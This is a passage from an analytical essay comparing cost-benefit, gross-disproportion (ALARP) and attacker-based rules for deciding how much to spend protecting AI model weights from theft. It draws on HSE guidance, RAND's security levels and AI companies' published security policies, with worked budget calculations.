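where the benefit is the money value of the harm the measure averts. With a disproportion factor of 3, a company must take a measure that averts £10,000 of harm if it costs £30,000 or less. The net-benefit rule is the same test with a factor of 1.

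HSE has no algorithm for setting the factor, and its inspectors decide case by case. It does have starting points, some of which go back to its evidence at the 1987 public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Its major hazards division uses similar ones:

| Setting | Risk | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B inquiry | To workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | To the public, low | 2 |
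| Sizewell B inquiry | To the public, high | 10 |
| Major hazards | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| Major hazards | On the border of unacceptable | At least 10 |

The factor rises with the risk, which is how HSE interprets Tucker's remark about cost. In the unacceptable region, where no cost justifies failing to reduce the risk, the factor is effectively infinite.

The guidance isn't entirely consistent about high factors. The checklist calls a factor above 10 "unlikely", while the major hazards division treats 10 as the minimum at the border. The division also warns that a factor of 2 may not differ meaningfully from 1 once inspectors allow for errors in the estimates.

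In Gordon and Loeb's terms, a factor of *k* tells a firm to keep spending until the last dollar averts only 1/*k* of a dollar:

−*S*_z × *L* = 1/*k*.

This gives the same budget as multiplying the loss by *k* and then applying the net-benefit rule. The 37% ceiling also scales with *k*, to about 110% of the expected loss at a factor of 3 and 368% at a factor of 10. The small firm in the worked case had an expected loss of $200,000 and an optimal budget of $41,421. A factor of 3 would raise its budget to about $145,000. A factor of 10 would raise it to about $347,000, and the programme as a whole would then cost 2.2 times what it saves.

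The result also depends on what counts as one measure. The Coal Board lumped all its roadways together to make the cost look prohibitive, and the court separated them. Similarly, when a measure is too expensive across a whole system, HSE wants the company to check whether it would be reasonable at the riskiest or cheapest locations.

When a company chooses between several options, though, HSE compares each option or combination with the current situation. It expects the company to adopt the one that leaves the least risk without a grossly disproportionate cost, and it won't accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper.

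Read literally, that could let a poor measure pass when it is grouped with a good one. The three measures available to the company with customer records would pass as a package even at a factor of 1, although only the login keys pass when tested separately.

HSE also ignores whether a company can afford a measure, because it wants to hold large and small firms to the same standard. Established good practice is the minimum. Cost-benefit analysis can add to a company's obligations, but it can't justify departing from good practice unless the company's alternative is clearly at least as effective.

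### A chemical plant

The checklist includes a worked example in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion during its life is about 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the money value of one such casualty and by that chance.

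| Casualties | Value of each (2003) | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

A measure that removed the risk entirely would therefore be worth £9,283. Because an explosion would be so serious, HSE uses a factor of 10 and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

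At these values, the casualties of one explosion add up to about £37 million, and ten times the expected harm is only a quarter of 1% of that. A high factor doesn't produce a large budget if the chance of an accident is small enough.

The chance of an accident is also the least reliable number in the calculation. HSE's major hazards division says that estimates of accident frequency may be out by a factor of ten or more. If the true rate at this plant were 1 in 10,000 a year, a measure that removed the risk would be worth about £93,000 before any disproportion factor.

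HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs could be out by a factor of 3 or more, and that a company which hasn't used the most pessimistic values has no compelling case for refusing a measure if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor. Suppose the chemical company refuses a measure that costs £200,000, about 21.5 times the benefit. That is more than double the limit of 10 times, but HSE wouldn't find the refusal convincing if the inputs could be out by a factor of 3. The measure would have to cost about £280,000 before the refusal looked safe.

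### Why favour safety at all?

HSE describes the test as a "bias on the side of safety". Edwards legally requires this bias, and HSE also gives its own reasons for it, some stronger than others.

One reason to spend more than the harm averted is that the estimates are rough. HSE argues that giving more weight to benefits as the risk rises partly compensates for this imprecision, because a mistake about a large risk can cause more unexpected deaths than a mistake about a small one. A critic can answer that estimates may be too high as well as too low, and that a risk-neutral company should use the average.

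But the average may be well above the best guess. Suppose the analysts at the chemical plant think 1 in 100,000 is the most natural estimate but consider 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million just as likely. The average of the three rates is 3.7 in 100,000, so the expected harm is 3.7 times what the middle estimate implies. A disproportion factor of 3 or 4 then only corrects the estimate, and even someone who follows the net-benefit rule should accept it.

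This argument doesn't justify a factor if the estimates are already cautious. HSE's major hazards division applies its factors to "cautious best estimates", so it may count the same caution twice. A company that calculated the average properly would have no further reason to apply a factor for uncertainty about the rate.

Another reason is that people object more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE believes that companies should take this into account when deciding what is grossly disproportionate, though it admits that no court has ruled on the point. In the chemical plant example, 20 deaths in one accident count exactly 20 times as much as one death, so the aversion to large accidents can only be included through the disproportion factor. Whether this aversion is reasonable is a separate question that matters a great deal for catastrophic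 theft.

The major hazards division also invokes the precautionary principle. It expects a company to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face if there is good reason to think serious harm could occur and the evidence is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule them out with confidence. This argument applies best to unlikely events with severe consequences, where HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest. The drawback is that the less a company knows, the harder it is to show that it has done enough.

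None of these reasons explains why the factor was up to 3 for workers at Sizewell B but 10 for high risks to the public. One plausible explanation is consent, since workers know about the risk and get paid to be there, while people living near a reactor mostly didn't choose the risk and may get nothing in return.

### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

The main objection to a high factor is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. At HSE's 2003 values, preventing one death is worth about £1.3 million. With a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £13 million to prevent one. If other measures can prevent deaths at £1.3 million each, the same money would save ten people.

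Bat conservation in Britain offers a real comparison of this kind, although British habitat law doesn't use disproportion factors. Fingleton reports that the HS2 railway spent £100 million on a tunnel to protect 300 bats. A conservation charity received £180,000 for its nationwide horseshoe bat programmes, and one site it protected held more than 1,100 bats.

Fingleton argues more broadly that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because regulators demand costly improvements with negligible benefits. Consumers and taxpayers pay for this, and low-carbon power stations take longer to build. He adds that other countries don't use gross disproportion.

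A defender of the test can reply that if a company saved the money, most of it would go to shareholders or customers, not to hospitals or road safety. The objection relies on a single budget for saving lives, which a private company doesn't have. This reply is strongest for private companies that can't pass their costs on. It is weaker for the nuclear projects Fingleton discusses, because the state pays for defence projects and households pay for power stations through their bills.

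It is also unclear how much of the waste comes from the disproportion factor. In one of Fingleton's examples, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters during the British approval process, which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the 1 mSv limit for the public, the filters lowered each exposed person's chance of a fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million a year. HSE doubles the value of preventing a death when the cause is cancer, so the benefit comes to a little over a penny per person per year. A factor of 10 would raise that to about 13 pence, which still seems too little to have made an expensive redesign compulsory.

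Fingleton gives a better explanation. He found that most ALARP assessments in the nuclear sector rely on qualitative arguments and make little attempt to count costs. Operators often add controls because they expect that to be less work than arguing with the regulator. He recommends using cost-benefit analysis more widely, which would remove many of his worst examples even if the factor stayed at 10.

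The test does take some account of harm elsewhere. If a measure shifts risk from the same hazard onto other people, as when a ventilation system blows workshop fumes into the street, HSE tells companies to subtract that risk from the measure's benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard that is more dangerous than the original, they shouldn't adopt it. But a company only has to consider risks under its control. Fingleton notes that slow safety improvements at a dockyard could affect the safety of vessels at sea, and that no single body is responsible for the total risk.

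He also doubts whether the word "gross" belongs in the law. In early cases, courts asked only whether a precaution was disproportionate to the risk, and in later ones they required gross disproportion. Then Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether that comment is binding. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon, says the court examined the test in 2011 and expects Fingleton's proposal to matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

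Fingleton proposed replacing the gross disproportion test with one of plain proportionality. A court would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost of the measure, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The UK government replied in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that it would define the term in legislation for the nuclear industry. It planned to consult by summer and finalise any changes before the end of 2026, and promised to maintain the existing level of protection.

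ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use and expects to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The American nuclear regulator has proposed dropping a related rule, that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026). The factors in the table may therefore not stay in use for long in the sector that has relied on them most.

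### Deliberate attack

Edwards and the chemical plant example are both about accidents. Unlike a falling rock, a thief looks for the weakest defence. HSE tells companies to consider outside events they can't control if they can limit the consequences, and gives an earthquake as its example.

The nearest British law on attacks is the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people a bomber murdered at Manchester Arena in 2017. It applies to many public venues where 200 or more people may gather. Venues must have procedures for protecting people during an attack, such as evacuation and lockdown. Most venues expecting 800 or more people must also take measures to reduce their vulnerability to attack. Parliament passed the Act in April 2025, but its requirements will not take effect until spring 2027 at the earliest.

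Both duties apply only so far as is "reasonably practicable", the same phrase as in Edwards, but the Home Office's statutory guidance, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), defines it as "proportionate". The venue's operator weighs the protection a step would give against its cost, time and difficulty. These factors are close to Asquith's money, time and trouble, but the definition doesn't include gross disproportion. The operator may also consider what it can afford, which HSE doesn't allow.

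The Home Office also leaves out the probability of an attack. The Act is based on the assumption that terrorists might strike anywhere, so an operator doesn't have to estimate the chance of an attack on its own premises, only consider what would reduce harm if one happened. In Gordon and Loeb's notation, this sets the threat *t* to 1. A restaurant that treated a very unlikely attack as certain in a cost-benefit analysis would have to spend enormous sums. Affordability and a general sense of proportion limit its spending instead.

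The Home Office had a practical reason for legislating. It cites 2019 research, based on a survey of 550 organisations, which found that without a legal duty they often put counter-terrorism behind work the law required, such as fire safety. The same could happen with any security measure that mostly protects other people.

A court might still read the Act in light of Edwards, since the words are the same. Such a case is less likely to start, like Edwards, with a compensation claim, because the Act gives victims no right to compensation for a breach of its duties. Rulings would more probably come from disputes with the Security Industry Authority, which will enforce the Act.

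Nuclear sites would be a closer comparison for model weights, since a state or a terrorist group might want to steal what the sites hold. But Fingleton's terms of reference excluded nuclear security, so his account of how the industry uses factors of 1 and 10 covers only safety. Nuclear safety and security are also separate purposes of ONR in law.

Applying the gross disproportion test to the theft of model weights would therefore extend a rule made for accidents. Martyn's Law does not require an estimate of how likely an attack is, which is the hardest thing to estimate about weight theft. But a disproportion factor multiplies expected harm, which can't be calculated without that probability.

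## The case for fixing protection by the attacker to be resisted

The third rule, protection by attacker, doesn't need an estimate of how likely a theft is, because it starts from what the thief can do. A company names the strongest attacker it must resist, works out how that attacker could reach the weights, and installs whatever would stop the attack, without weighing the cost of each measure.

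### How RAND grades protection

RAND based its five security levels on the capabilities of attackers. Its researchers sorted attacking operations into five classes by skill, money and staff. With the help of 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, they gave each class a score from 1 to 5 on each of 38 ways of stealing model weights, according to how likely a single operation in that class was to succeed against an ordinary tech company. They placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against. Eight methods scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates but higher for states, so defences against them first appear at levels 4 and 5.

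RAND put criminal syndicates and disloyal employees in the same class because defending against them takes similar investment, but cost was not a formal criterion for classifying attackers.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Not specified |
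| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can each run over 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | 8 |

Level 3 relies largely on restricting people and software. Few employees may access the weights, and only through an interface that makes copying difficult.

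At level 4, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It uses processors that keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The limit works because the weights are so large. A two-terabyte file would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second.

Level 5 requires a company to cut the stored weights off from every outside network, supervise everyone who comes near them, and accept hardware only from extremely reliable suppliers. The company also has to put security ahead of keeping the service running, for example by refusing to connect an outside device to fix an urgent fault.

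The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

Later work has made the levels more specific. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It describes the level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, backed by infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft's design puts development on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights sit in enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code can run. A physical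 limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

The drafters aren't sure a private company could meet this standard. They ask whether it could vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between sites against a state. If no one can, companies might be unable to train a model across several locations.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that companies can build level 5 facilities today with proven technology. But it covers only running trained models, and it recommends the design for national security and emergency response, so it doesn't settle whether a company could develop its models at level 5.

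The US standards agency, NIST, has started to take up this work. Its agenda for a July workshop on data centre security included talks on the task force's draft and on a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026).

Protecting the weights doesn't protect everything a rival might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI models, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation.

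### What companies have promised

RAND's levels match measures to attackers, but RAND didn't tell companies which level to reach. It calls the extension to know-how ["descriptive rather than prescriptive"]. So far, the requirement to reach a particular level has come mainly from the companies' own policies, which tie protection to what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 11 of 12 published policies covered weight security.

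Anthropic's early policies were close to a pure attacker rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined the protections each level of capability would require and committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In 2025 it had a security standard for models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons. The standard was meant to stop most attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Before May, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month, a revision that Anthropic (2026) calls minor extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

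In 2026 Anthropic separated what it promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers two thresholds at which a state might want the weights badly:

- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** This applies to a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic promises at least its existing protections, but recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
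- **Automated research.** This applies to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects, and again recommends roughly level 4 for the industry.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because a careful developer that stopped while others carried on would lose influence over how AI develops. The recommended level of protection also depends on who the plausible attackers are. If rival developers accepted a credible safety regime, they wouldn't have to treat each other as threats, and each could need less protection.

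The other two leading companies' policies were less definite in 2025. OpenAI required "appropriate security controls" during development for models that reached its High threshold, such as a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. At its Critical threshold, which includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new biological weapon, OpenAI required safeguards during development whether or not it planned to release the model. But AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety practices, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say which attackers its High standard should stop and hadn't yet written its Critical standard. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale and recommended levels 2 to 4 depending on the capability, with roughly level 4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. It stressed that these were only recommendations.

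The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to sort models into measurable tiers of risk. Each signatory must include at least one tier its model hasn't reached. The code also asks signatories to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Companies therefore put their choice of attacker in writing, but the code leaves much of that choice to them.

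None of these security provisions mentions ALARP or a disproportion factor, and none compares the cost of a single measure with the harm it would avert. Anthropic does weigh risks and benefits at a higher level, since its regular risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

The thresholds also require someone to judge probabilities before deciding how much protection a model needs. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends partly on whether a model adds "expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic asks developers to argue that theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

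### Why leave out the probability?

The best argument for the attacker rule is that it may be impossible to estimate the chance of a state theft, whereas people can learn something about what states are able to do. The public record is a poor guide to that chance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. An estimate based on public attacks would therefore be too low, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows by how much.

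Judging measures one at a time can also go wrong when an attacker has several ways in. Suppose a state could steal the weights by bribing an engineer, compromising a supplier or exploiting a software flaw, and each would certainly work. Blocking only one of these averts no harm, because the state would use another. The measure's benefit is therefore zero, so it fails both the net-benefit rule and the gross disproportion test, whatever the factor. Blocking all three prevents the theft. RAND similarly warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Someone who follows the net-benefit rule can correctly answer that the company should test the three measures as a package, but the company can only learn which measures belong in the package by working out what the attacker could do.

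A company can also order buildings to meet a fixed level of protection well before it has a model worth stealing, when an estimate of the expected loss would still be mostly guesswork. Thiergart and colleagues argue that secure buildings and specialised chips take years to plan and that companies can't add them quickly once a threat becomes urgent. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

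An auditor can also check whether a company has followed the rule, for example by finding out whether its storage network has an outside connection, how many people have access to the weights, or whether the limit on outgoing data works. There is no similar way to check a company's claim that the chance of theft is 2%.

However, passing the audit doesn't prove that the attacker would fail. RAND's experts disagreed most about the levels meant to stop states, and RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The definitions are also less absolute than the rule suggests. Level 4 is defined in terms of probability, since it is supposed to "likely" stop "most" standard operations. If a level stopped 95% of operations and a state made ten independent attempts, the state would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

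### Who would enforce a level

A company can easily lower a protection level it sets for itself, so RAND has also studied how others might enforce one. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Regulators and industry bodies created them because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce enough security. Mitch and colleagues propose three such regimes for AI, along with a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

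| Model | Who has to comply | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
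| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on their case studies and interviews. Only the first model would set an explicit goal of protecting against state attackers, and it would need a new law from Congress. Mitch and colleagues think this strict regime may be warranted if policymakers believe AI could cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter models may be enough if they don't.

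They also recommend adjusting requirements to each company's risk and its capacity to meet them, but HSE refuses to adjust for capacity. If a small developer trained a model as dangerous as a large one's, a thief would gain as much from stealing it, so a lower requirement would be hard to defend under the attacker rule.

### Where spending stops

The attacker rule sets no point at which more protection stops being worth its cost. If resisting a state costs $20 billion, the company must spend that much. If no amount would be enough, it must give up the model, just as British regulators require an activity to be given up when its risk is unacceptable. There is also no reason in the rule to prepare for an attacker with $1 billion and not one with $2 billion.

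In practice, cost influences the choice of level. AI Lab Watch argues that companies aren't planning for level 5 because it would slow their research and make them less competitive. The policies it quotes allow safeguards to depend on what competitors do. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it said so publicly, stayed more protective than the rival and didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the recommended protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

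Choosing a level therefore implies a view about the probability of theft, even if nobody states it. Suppose level 5 would cost a company $5 billion more than level 4, and a theft would cause $100 billion of harm. If the company is risk-neutral, counts all of that harm and chooses level 4, it is acting as if level 5 would cut the chance of theft by less than five percentage points.

Defenders of the rule can accept this and reply that outsiders can at least challenge a published level. When Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, for example, it published the new exclusions, and AI Lab Watch objected that many outside attackers could get in by hacking an insider's account. If Anthropic had instead lowered a private estimate of the chance of theft from 5% to 2%, nobody outside the company could have objected.

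This reply is really an argument for publishing the reasoning, and a regulator could require a company to publish its probability estimates too. HSE's chemical plant example gives its accident rate, casualties and disproportion factor, so anyone can dispute them. The reply also depends on the company naming an attacker, which OpenAI hadn't done in its High standard. Outsiders who know the chosen level still need to know whether the company has reached it, and AI Lab Watch notes that a company can't easily prove this even if it wants to. Of the models that Mitch and colleagues propose, only government-enforced standards would have the government test each company's defences by trying to break in.

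## The first two rules applied to the same theft

Unlike protection by attacker, the net-benefit rule and the gross disproportion test both compare the cost of a measure with the harm it averts, so both can be applied to the example theft. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, describe an "apparent conflict" between the two rules. In the terms of the Gordon-Loeb model, they use the same equation and differ in one number.

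### One equation for both rules

A disproportion factor of *k* moves the Gordon-Loeb stopping point to

−*S*_z × *kL* = 1,

so a company under the British duty behaves like a risk-neutral firm whose loss is *k* times larger. This is an original combination of the two rules. Gordon and Loeb never mention gross disproportion, and HSE's guidance has no breach function.

The factor *k* and the loss affect the budget only through their product. Someone who puts the loss at $100 billion and applies a factor of 3 will buy as much protection as someone who puts it at $300 billion and applies no factor. For a theft whose damage nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten, the choice of *k* may therefore matter less than the estimate of the loss.

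For log-convex breach functions, the 37 percent ceiling becomes *k*/e of the expected loss. This passes 100 percent once *k* is greater than e, about 2.72, so a larger factor can require a company to spend more than it expects to lose, depending on the breach function. For the family *v* / (α*z* + 1) that Gordon and Loeb used in their worked case, the ceiling is only *k*/4, so required spending can exceed the expected loss only if *k* is above 4.

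In one of Gordon and Loeb's own cases, which uses their second family of breach functions, a firm with $400,000 at stake and a 90% vulnerability should spend nothing. A factor of 10 widens the range of vulnerabilities that merit spending from roughly 10–70% to about 0.5–97.5%, and the same firm has to spend $1.27 million. That is 3.5 times its expected loss of $360,000, close to the general ceiling, and more than three times what a certain breach would cost. The spending lowers the chance of a breach to 24% and cuts the expected loss by about $265,000.

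### Budgets for the example theft

The example theft has a 20% chance of success and would cost the company $10 billion and outsiders $90 billion. Calculating budgets also requires a breach function, here *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1), with α set at 2 per billion dollars. The first $1 billion of extra protection cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 6.7%, and the second cuts it to 4%. Both the losses and α are assumptions.

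The stopping point is

*z* = [√(*v* × α × *kL*) − 1] / α.

If the company counts only its own loss and applies no factor, *v* × α × *L* is 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4. The square root is 2, and the budget is (2 − 1) / 2, or $0.5 billion.

| Loss counted | Factor *k* | Extra spending | Chance of theft afterwards | Harm the next $1 billion would avert | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's, $10 billion | 1 | $0.50 billion | 10% | $5.0 billion | $9.5 billion |
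| Everyone's, $100 billion | 1 | $2.66 billion | 3.2% | $0.76 billion | $14.2 billion |
| Everyone's, $100 billion | 3 | $4.98 billion | 1.8% | $0.28 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Everyone's, $100 billion | 10 | $9.50 billion | 1.0% | $0.09 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Company's, $10 billion | 10 | $2.66 billion | 3.2% | $0.76 billion | $14.2 billion |

The last two columns count harm to the company and outsiders alike, whichever loss the company used to set its budget.

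Counting everyone's loss multiplies the company's budget by more than five, and applying a gross disproportion factor of 10 multiplies it by another 3.6. The resulting $9.5 billion budget is still less than half of the $20 billion expected loss and far below the $73.6 billion ceiling. Early spending on protection is so effective in this example (the first dollar averts $40 of harm) that the company reaches a low risk before it has spent very much.

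The company that ignores outsiders' losses and the company that applies a factor of 10 to everyone's loss each produce a net benefit of $9.5 billion for the world. The figures match because, under this breach function, acting as if the loss were a tenth of its true size is exactly as costly as acting as if it were ten times its true size. The first company leaves cheap protection unbought, and the second pays for protection that averts little loss. A risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either.

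In the bottom row, applying a factor of 10 to the company's own loss gives the same $2.66 billion budget as counting everyone's loss with no factor, because the total loss happens to be ten times the company's. That budget is a third larger than the company's own expected loss of $2 billion. A shareholder would call it wasteful, but it is the best of the budgets for everyone taken together.

HSE wouldn't calculate the bottom row this way. It applies the factor to harm to people, and treats the company's own savings from a measure, such as avoided damage, as a reduction in the measure's cost. If the company's $10 billion loss counts as a saving of this kind, the stopping point becomes

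−*S*_z × (10 + *k* × 90) = 1,

with losses in billions of dollars. For everyone's loss and a factor of 10, the budget falls slightly, from $9.5 billion to $9.0 billion. A company that left out the $90 billion would have nothing to apply the factor to and would be back at $0.5 billion.

A constant factor is also a simplification, because HSE's factors shrink as the risk falls, and the company's spending lowers the risk. Suppose the factor falls in a straight line, from 10 when the chance of theft is 20% to 1 when the chance is zero. The company would then stop spending at about $4 billion, where the chance of theft is 2.2% and the factor is about 2. With a constant factor of 10, it would spend more than twice as much.

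The spending *z* includes more than the security bill. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* allows an operator to count lost profit, for instance from shutting down a power station to install a measure. The Ministry of Defence (2019) includes any loss of defence capability. An AI company could likewise count slower research. HSE would check whether the company had lost the income or only postponed it. If production is only deferred, HSE allows little more than interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs.

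British regulators wouldn't settle a case by this arithmetic alone. ONR describes the test as primarily qualitative and says most cases don't need a cost-benefit analysis. The equation is useful mainly for working out what a given factor implies.

### When a factor of ten costs very little

Under the breach function in the table, each further dollar removes a smaller share of the remaining risk. In Gordon and Loeb's other family, *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), each dollar removes the same share. With α at 1 per billion dollars and *v* at 20%, each billion spent cuts the chance of theft to a fifth of what it was, from 20% to 4%, then 0.8%, then 0.16%.

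The budgets are now $0.73 billion if the company counts only its own loss, $2.16 billion if it counts everyone's, and $3.59 billion if it also applies a factor of 10. Each step adds $1.43 billion.

At the stopping point, the harm averted by the last dollar is the share of risk it removes, multiplied by the remaining chance and the loss. If the share never changes, a loss ten times larger means that the company should stop at a chance ten times smaller. Cutting the chance to a tenth always costs the same amount, however low it already is, so a factor of *k* adds

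ln *k* / (−α × ln *v*)

to the budget. For a factor of 3 that comes to $0.68 billion. The remaining chance of theft is 6.2% in the smallest of the three budgets, 0.62% in the middle one and 0.062% in the largest.

Here a company that wrongly applies a factor of 10 gives up only about $0.9 billion of net benefit, while one that ignores harm to outsiders gives up about $4.2 billion. If protection works like this, a high factor guards against underestimating the loss and sacrifices relatively little net benefit.

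But it depends on a demanding assumption, that the company can keep buying independent defences without limit, each as effective for its price as the last. RAND's higher levels do call for several independent layers, but the eighth layer may cost more than the first or fail for the same reasons. A dishonest administrator, for example, might get through several layers at once. The function in the table, where further protection gets steadily less effective, seems the safer assumption for a large budget, but no data exist to fit either function.

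### When protection works badly

How much the factor matters also depends on α. If an intelligence service can find a way around most defences, a billion dollars may reduce the risk much less than the example assumes. The next table uses the function *v* / (α*z* + 1) again, with everyone's loss included and protection ten and then a hundred times less effective.

| Chance of theft after the first $1 billion | Harm the first dollar averts | Budget, *k* = 1 | Budget, *k* = 3 | Budget, *k* = 10 |
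|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | $40 | $2.7 billion | $5.0 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 16.7% | $4 | $5.0 billion | $12.3 billion | $26.6 billion |
| 19.6% | $0.40 | $0 | $4.8 billion | $50.0 billion |

In the bottom row, the company should buy no extra protection under the net-benefit rule, because even the first dollar averts only 40 cents of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, it must spend $50 billion, two and a half times the expected loss, to halve the chance of theft, averting $10 billion of expected harm.

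With a factor of 10 and this breach function, the budget exceeds the expected loss whenever the first dollar spent averts between about 13 cents and $7.87 of that loss. Below that range, protection is so ineffective that the company buys little or none. Above it, the company gets most of the benefit from the first part of its spending. The factor therefore has its largest effect on measures that work, but not very well. Defences against a state may well be like this, and then the choice between the two rules could decide whether a company spends nothing or tens of billions of dollars.

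A company that counted only its own $10 billion loss, with no factor, would spend nothing in either of the lower two rows.

### Testing measures together or one at a time

All the budgets so far come from testing each further dollar. The result is very different if the company tests its whole programme at once and asks only whether the total cost is grossly disproportionate to the total harm averted. The programme then passes as long as

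*z* ≤ *k* × [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L*.

In the original example, with everyone's loss counted, any programme costing up to $19.5 billion passes at a factor of 1, and any costing up to $199.5 billion passes at a factor of 10. At that upper limit, the company would spend twice the total damage of a theft to remove a 20% chance of it.

These limits are almost exactly one and ten times the $20 billion expected loss. Once a programme removes nearly all of the risk, its benefit can hardly grow, but the package test lets spending rise until it reaches *k* times that benefit. The early dollars avert far more than they cost, so the total can pass the test even when the later dollars avert almost nothing. At $19.5 billion, the last dollar averts 2.5 cents of harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 40 to 1 under a test meant to allow 1 to 1. At $199.5 billion, the ratio is 4,000 to 1.

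The $19.5 billion programme passes at a factor of 1, but its net benefit is zero, so everyone taken together would be just as well off if the company had done nothing. Spending $2.66 billion instead gives a net benefit of $14.2 billion.

British guidance contains wording for both approaches. Under HSE's rule for choosing between options, a company chooses the safest one that passes when compared with the present situation, which amounts to a package test. Suppose one option costs $9.5 billion and leaves a 1% chance of theft, and another costs $50 billion and leaves 0.2%. Compared with the present situation, the $50 billion option costs about 2.5 times the $19.8 billion of expected loss it averts, so it passes at a factor of 3 and HSE's wording would require it. Compared with the $9.5 billion option, however, the extra $40.5 billion averts only $0.8 billion of expected loss, a ratio of about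 50.

Other wording suggests that the test applies to the next measure. ONR weighs the sacrifice involved in "a further safety measure" against the risk reduction it could achieve. The Ministry of Defence compares the cost of any further risk reduction with the benefit "obtained from that Risk Reduction". For a new installation, where the cost of safety is hard to separate from the cost of building, HSE starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable and tests further measures against that. It also excludes "gold plating" from the cost of a measure, and ONR says that the law doesn't require best practice, only practice good enough to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

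Applying the test to the next measure also fits the facts of Edwards. According to CASCAIDr, more than half of the Coal Board's roads already had artificial support, so the next measure was to support one more road.

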